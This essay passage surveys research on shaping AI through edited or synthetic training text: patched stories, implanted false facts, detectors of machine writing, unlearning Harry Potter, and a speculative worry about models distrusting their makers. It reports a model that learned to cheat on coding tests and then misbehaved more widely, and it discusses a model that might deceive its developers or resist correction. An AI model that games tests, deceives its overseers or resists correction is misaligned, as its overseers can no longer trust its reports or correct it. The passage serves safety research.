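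The training would be fairly cheap with small models. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of theirs from scratch, on roughly 550 billion tokens, costs about $35,000. At that rate, adding a billion tokens to a finished model would cost about $64, plus a larger sum for post-training. The stories would probably cost more. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook calls a $5,000 grant "a useful drop in the bucket" towards generating about a billion tokens. He also did not have to pay anyone to look for contradictions.

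## Whether a model can tell that a text was edited or invented

Some readers discover an edit by finding another copy of the text and comparing the two. A language model trained on an edited version of a famous story has usually been trained on the original already, often many times. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given the first line of the first *Harry Potter* book, produced a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. A later article by the same team, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), calls this an extreme case, so models probably retain most stories less exactly. But the stories that a moral editor most wants to fix, such as *2001*, tend to be famous.

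### Fifty new copies against 950 old ones

Suppose a collection of training text contains 1,000 copies of a story in which a machine kills its inventor. An editor has patched 50 of them so that the machine spares him, and all the copies are identical up to the last paragraph. If a model gives the new ending a probability of q and the old one 1 − q, the choice of ending adds

L(q) = −50 log q − 950 log(1 − q)

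to the total that training lowers. This is smallest when 50/q = 950/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.05. The model that predicts best therefore gives the new ending 5 percent, exactly its share of the copies. To raise that to 50 percent, the editor would have to add 900 more patched copies or remove 900 of the originals.

If the patched copies also share a style, perhaps because a language model smoothed the sentences throughout, the model being trained can learn to expect the new ending after that style and the old ending everywhere else. Training favors this because it lowers the loss. A model that only matches the overall frequencies has a loss of about 0.2 per copy on the ending (using natural logarithms), while one that uses the style has almost none. The model that uses the style has learned the patched story perfectly, but it will still describe the murder to anyone who asks about the story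 in ordinary words.

The style doesn't have to identify the edited texts perfectly. If ten of the 950 originals shared it, the new ending would still have a probability of 50/60, or about 83 percent, after that style, and zero after any other.

This simplified illustration covers only how a model divides its expectations between two versions of a story. Real copies differ in many small ways, and a model also learns about a story from reviews, summaries and jokes. It may apply what it learns from one story to others, so a patched story could improve its conduct even if the model never predicts the new ending.

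Krestnikov (2026) offers some evidence on that narrower point in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability. When one consistent false rule produced the wrong solutions, the correct ones got between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, depending on model size. When the errors were random, the correct solutions got 59.0 percent in an 86-million-parameter model, though smaller models showed no such preference.

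The consistent errors thus kept roughly their share, while the random ones lost some of theirs. This result may not carry over from mathematics problems to stories, and one false rule of a different kind did lose some of its share. Still, an editor who changes fifty copies should probably give them all the same ending, because fifty different endings would each make up only 0.1 percent of the copies.

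### Signs of machine writing

A developer who patches thousands of stories will almost certainly use a language model, and texts by the same model have much in common. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each, then tested it on new ones. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. When the task was to tell apart four sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

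Much of the evidence is in the word choice, because shuffling the words of each answer barely reduced the classifier's accuracy. But the classifier was still right more than 90 percent of the time when another model rephrased or translated the answers, so a developer can't count on rewording to hide where a synthetic story came from. Sun and colleagues also found that a model trained on another model's answers can inherit many of that model's habits.

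They studied texts written entirely by a model, whereas most of a patched story is still the original author's work. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a detector for mixed texts, which scores each word by how heavily an AI has edited it. Together, the scores show where the edits are, how much of the text they cover and how heavy they are. When the detector sorted whole texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-written, it scored 0.916 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. A program like this may well find edits that a human reader would miss.

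Other signs are much cruder. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, report in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that the name "Sarah Chen" once appeared 439,000 times in their synthetic documents. Nobody would have noticed this from a single document. The researchers solved the problem by giving the writing model random names and a list of things to avoid.

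Both detectors learned from examples that researchers had labelled, but a model in pretraining gets no such labels. Recognizing the writer still helps it predict text, because the next words are easier to predict if the first page shows who is writing. A model could recognize that a page was machine-written and still learn its content as it would from any other page.

### Whether a warning changes what a model learns

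Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) provided the first good evidence that models can learn to weigh their sources, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They made up aliases for famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote definitions saying who each alias stood for. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters. Definitions with one string always agreed with the questions and answers in the rest of the training text ("What did xyz do? Queen"), while those with the other string never did.

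They then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, this time without any questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had begun with the reliable string. Nothing in this second round of training rewarded relying more on those definitions, so the model must have learned to do so in the first.

The effect was small but grew with model size, and the researchers caution that they used only toy data. They were also puzzled that, in a direct test of whom an alias stood for, definitions with a string the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable string. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one.

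In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used much more realistic documents and found that labels mattered little. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and another was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true.

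The credibility of the people and institutions in these documents had no strong effect on what the model believed. Replacing technical words with everyday ones weakened belief somewhat. The researchers then began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. When shown such a document and asked about it, the model easily recognized the document as untrustworthy. But training on these documents implanted the more plausible facts about as well as before, and the notice weakened belief only in the most absurd ones.

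A difference in training may explain the two results. In the experiment with aliases, the model had seen many examples in which one string went with useless definitions. In the later experiment, nothing else in the training had shown that documents with the notice were unreliable. A label may affect learning only after the model has seen examples that show how reliable the labelled text is.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing before each document a special tag that contained its fact. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions about them. The original model answered as if the fact were its own knowledge 9 percent of the time, and the model trained on 10,000 facts did so 86 percent of the time. The belief was weaker than one from training on a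 single fact, and the model gave it up more readily when a user objected. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn to treat statements in a certain tag as true, and it might also be possible to train a model in the same way to treat them as false.

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of framing that prevented belief. They trained the model on conversations with an instruction that called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if it believed the facts. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. This fits Anthropic's comparison with a child who plays a bully in a school play. The result also suggests that a gloss presenting a villain as a part to act could protect a model better than one saying that the villain is bad.

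A source's reliability also has limited influence on how models handle conflicting texts in a prompt, where no training takes place. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 models and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible information could reverse this preference. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved towards an answer even when told that its source was right 0 percent of the time. If repetition has as much effect in training, it favours the original version of a famous story, which has far more copies.

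### Implanted beliefs that fit badly

The false facts that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well when challenged. A model trained to believe in the new law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticize a text that stated the law. The more plausible falsehoods mostly survived such challenges, including a four-turn argument with another model.

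The researchers also looked for differences inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. They always tested the probe on a subject left out of its training. It caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the invented events too recent for the model to know about and three of the five that contradicted events the model did know about.

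A difference that a probe can find doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the statement. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, and the researchers think the probe may have relied on traces of this.

The best predictor of success was the probability the model gave the false version before training. A new ending for a forgotten magazine story should therefore be easy to implant, and an obedient HAL should be harder, more like the new law of gravity. Conflicting versions are less of a problem in fiction than in physics, though. Shakespeare's *King Lear* and Nahum Tate's can both exist, and a model can learn that Cordelia dies in one and marries in the other. It might simply learn a patched story as another version.

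Even a belief that passes these tests may not influence later training as the developer intended. When Claude learned to cheat on coding tasks, Anthropic saw it misbehave in other ways too. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an attempt to prevent this wider misbehaviour by first training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model came to speak well of cheating and defended this view when challenged.

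The researchers then let the model learn to cheat. It became more misaligned than models that had learned to cheat without the documents, with average scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. In models without the documents, a short instruction during training saying that cheating was fine in this case prevented the wider misbehaviour.

In another experiment, the documents linked cheating with particular ethical views, and models that learned to cheat then adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one. This is discouraging for an editor who wants to reform a famous villain, because a model already has many associations with the villain's name, which it wouldn't have with an unknown character's.

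A shared mark can also limit how widely a model applies what it learns, as the shared style does in the illustration. Slocum and colleagues began each synthetic document with a meaningless tag, which made the model less likely to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations. The Apollo researchers left the tag out because they wanted the facts used more widely. Their models could repeat the facts when asked but did not use them in other tasks.

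In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They trained a finished chat model, Qwen3-14B, on synthetic documents meant to give it a habit, such as promoting itself. The documents mentioned invented companies and products, and the model came to treat these as real. It also became more likely to believe in fictions the documents had never mentioned. It gave Harry Potter a 1 percent chance of being real before the training and 55 percent afterwards. For made-up names in general, the average after training was 58.8 percent, or 27.7 percent when each document began with a tag. But the tag also weakened the intended habit by 12.8 points on a scale of 100.

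The credulity seems to come mostly from training a model after it has learned to be an assistant. When Nutter and colleagues trained the pretrained version on the same documents and then added the resulting changes to the finished model, the figure for Harry Potter was 25 percent.

### Making a model forget Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove Harry Potter from a version of Meta's Llama 2. They replaced the names and other distinctive terms in the books with generic ones, recorded how the model would continue the generic text, and then trained it to continue the real text in the same way. This resembles patching, except that the aim was to leave the model with no specific knowledge of the books.

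The alteration seemed at first to have worked. The original model named Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger as Harry's two best friends, and the altered model named "a talking cat and a dragon". The altered model also described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and it completed the opening words "Ron and Hermione went" by saying they went to the park to play basketball.

Other researchers soon found that the old knowledge was still in the model. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that when asked in Russian who Harry Potter was, the model answered that he was a fictional character from J. K. Rowling's novels. The training had changed its answers in English much more than its knowledge. In *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), Adam Shostack also concluded that removing Harry Potter was harder than the original report had suggested.

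The altered model's answers in English also contradicted each other. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) lists some of them. When asked who wrote the series, the model answered that there was no book series called "Harry Potter", but it also described *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* as a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty. The generic replacements did not form one consistent story, so the model had no single new version to learn.

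Llama 2 is an old model, and the failure of this early attempt does not show that a story cannot be removed from a model. But a developer who edits only the English text of a famous book should expect the original to survive in translations, reviews and quotations. Testing the model with a few direct questions in English would not reveal this.

### Could a model come to distrust its makers?

The experiments so far test whether a model believes what it learns from invented documents. The essay *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (2026) raises a different worry, about what a model might conclude from the fact that someone invented them. It responds to attempts by Tice and colleagues and by Anthropic to train models on stories and documents about well-behaved AI, and it presents its argument as speculative.

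A capable model should be able to recognize invented documents as fabricated. Language models wrote them, and models are already good at inferring who wrote a text. Nothing else in the training text refers to them either, whereas a real novel is discussed in reviews, essays and conversations. The model might also notice gaps where a filter has removed things that the remaining text still mentions.

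A pretrained model has no settled character that could object to edited or invented texts. According to the essay, the danger comes in post-training, when the model takes on the character of an assistant and begins to reason about how its makers trained it. That character has to fit what the model has learned. The model has learned from real documents that researchers worry about controlling AI, and it may now infer that they filled its training data with made-up stories because they did not trust it. The hero of *The Matrix*, who discovers that his world is an illusion and rebels against those who built it, is a ready-made character for this situation. A model that identified with him might deceive its developers.

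One of several readers who replied in the comments pointed out that there is no empirical evidence for the central claim. He also thought a model with a good start would be less likely to resent that start than a model without one would be to resent its later training. He considered the work of Krasheninnikov and colleagues a weak foundation because Slocum and colleagues had since found that a source's apparent reliability made little difference.

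Another reader doubted that a model would single out these documents. Developers probably use synthetic text for several purposes, such as teaching models about machine-learning papers, and even real training text is never a natural sample of the world, because cost, quality and availability affect what is included. The model would also need either to understand its situation while still training on the documents or to recall them in detail much later. By then, they would already have given it a good start for the rest of its training.

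The essay's author accepted that the evidence was weak but defended the argument on two points. First, stories about AI may affect what a model believes about its makers and their intentions, whereas synthetic text meant to improve its abilities does not change its beliefs about the world. Second, the experiments on belief were small, with Slocum and colleagues using about 20 million tokens of synthetic text for each fact, compared with about 11 billion in the pretraining experiments with stories about AI. As models become more knowledgeable, they may represent such stories the way Llama represented the false law of gravity.

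The classifiers show that machine-written text is recognizable, which supports the first step of the argument. There is less support for the next step, from recognizing a text to discounting it. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article that explained their method, then used the method to implant false facts in that model. The facts took hold as well as before. Implanted facts also took hold at least as strongly in larger models as in smaller ones. In the experiment by Nutter and colleagues, training on invented documents made a model more likely to accept fictions.

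These findings don't rule out the worry, because the researchers didn't measure any model's attitude to its makers. The models were also much weaker than those the essay is about.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what the documents are for, and both the critics and the essay's author favour it. A developer could begin each story with a note saying that a language model wrote it as an example of how an AI might behave well. Slocum and colleagues tried similar notices, and their results suggest that such a note would not stop a model from learning plausible things. Anthropic's stories were openly fictional and still seemed to help. But a fixed mark on every document might confine the lesson to similar documents, as the tag partly did for Nutter and colleagues, so it would be sensible to vary the note's wording. The note should also avoid asking the model to pretend, because that framing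 kept the model from believing the facts.

The essay favors documents that make no false claims about the world, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Another reader suggested repeating real documents about cooperation between people and AI, although he and the essay's author both suspected there are too few.

A developer could test the worry by training two copies of a model on the same invented stories, adding an honest note to the stories for only one copy. It would then give both copies the same post-training, show them some of the stories, explain where the stories came from, and see whether either copy became less willing to accept correction. A third copy, trained without the stories, would show how much distrust to expect anyway.
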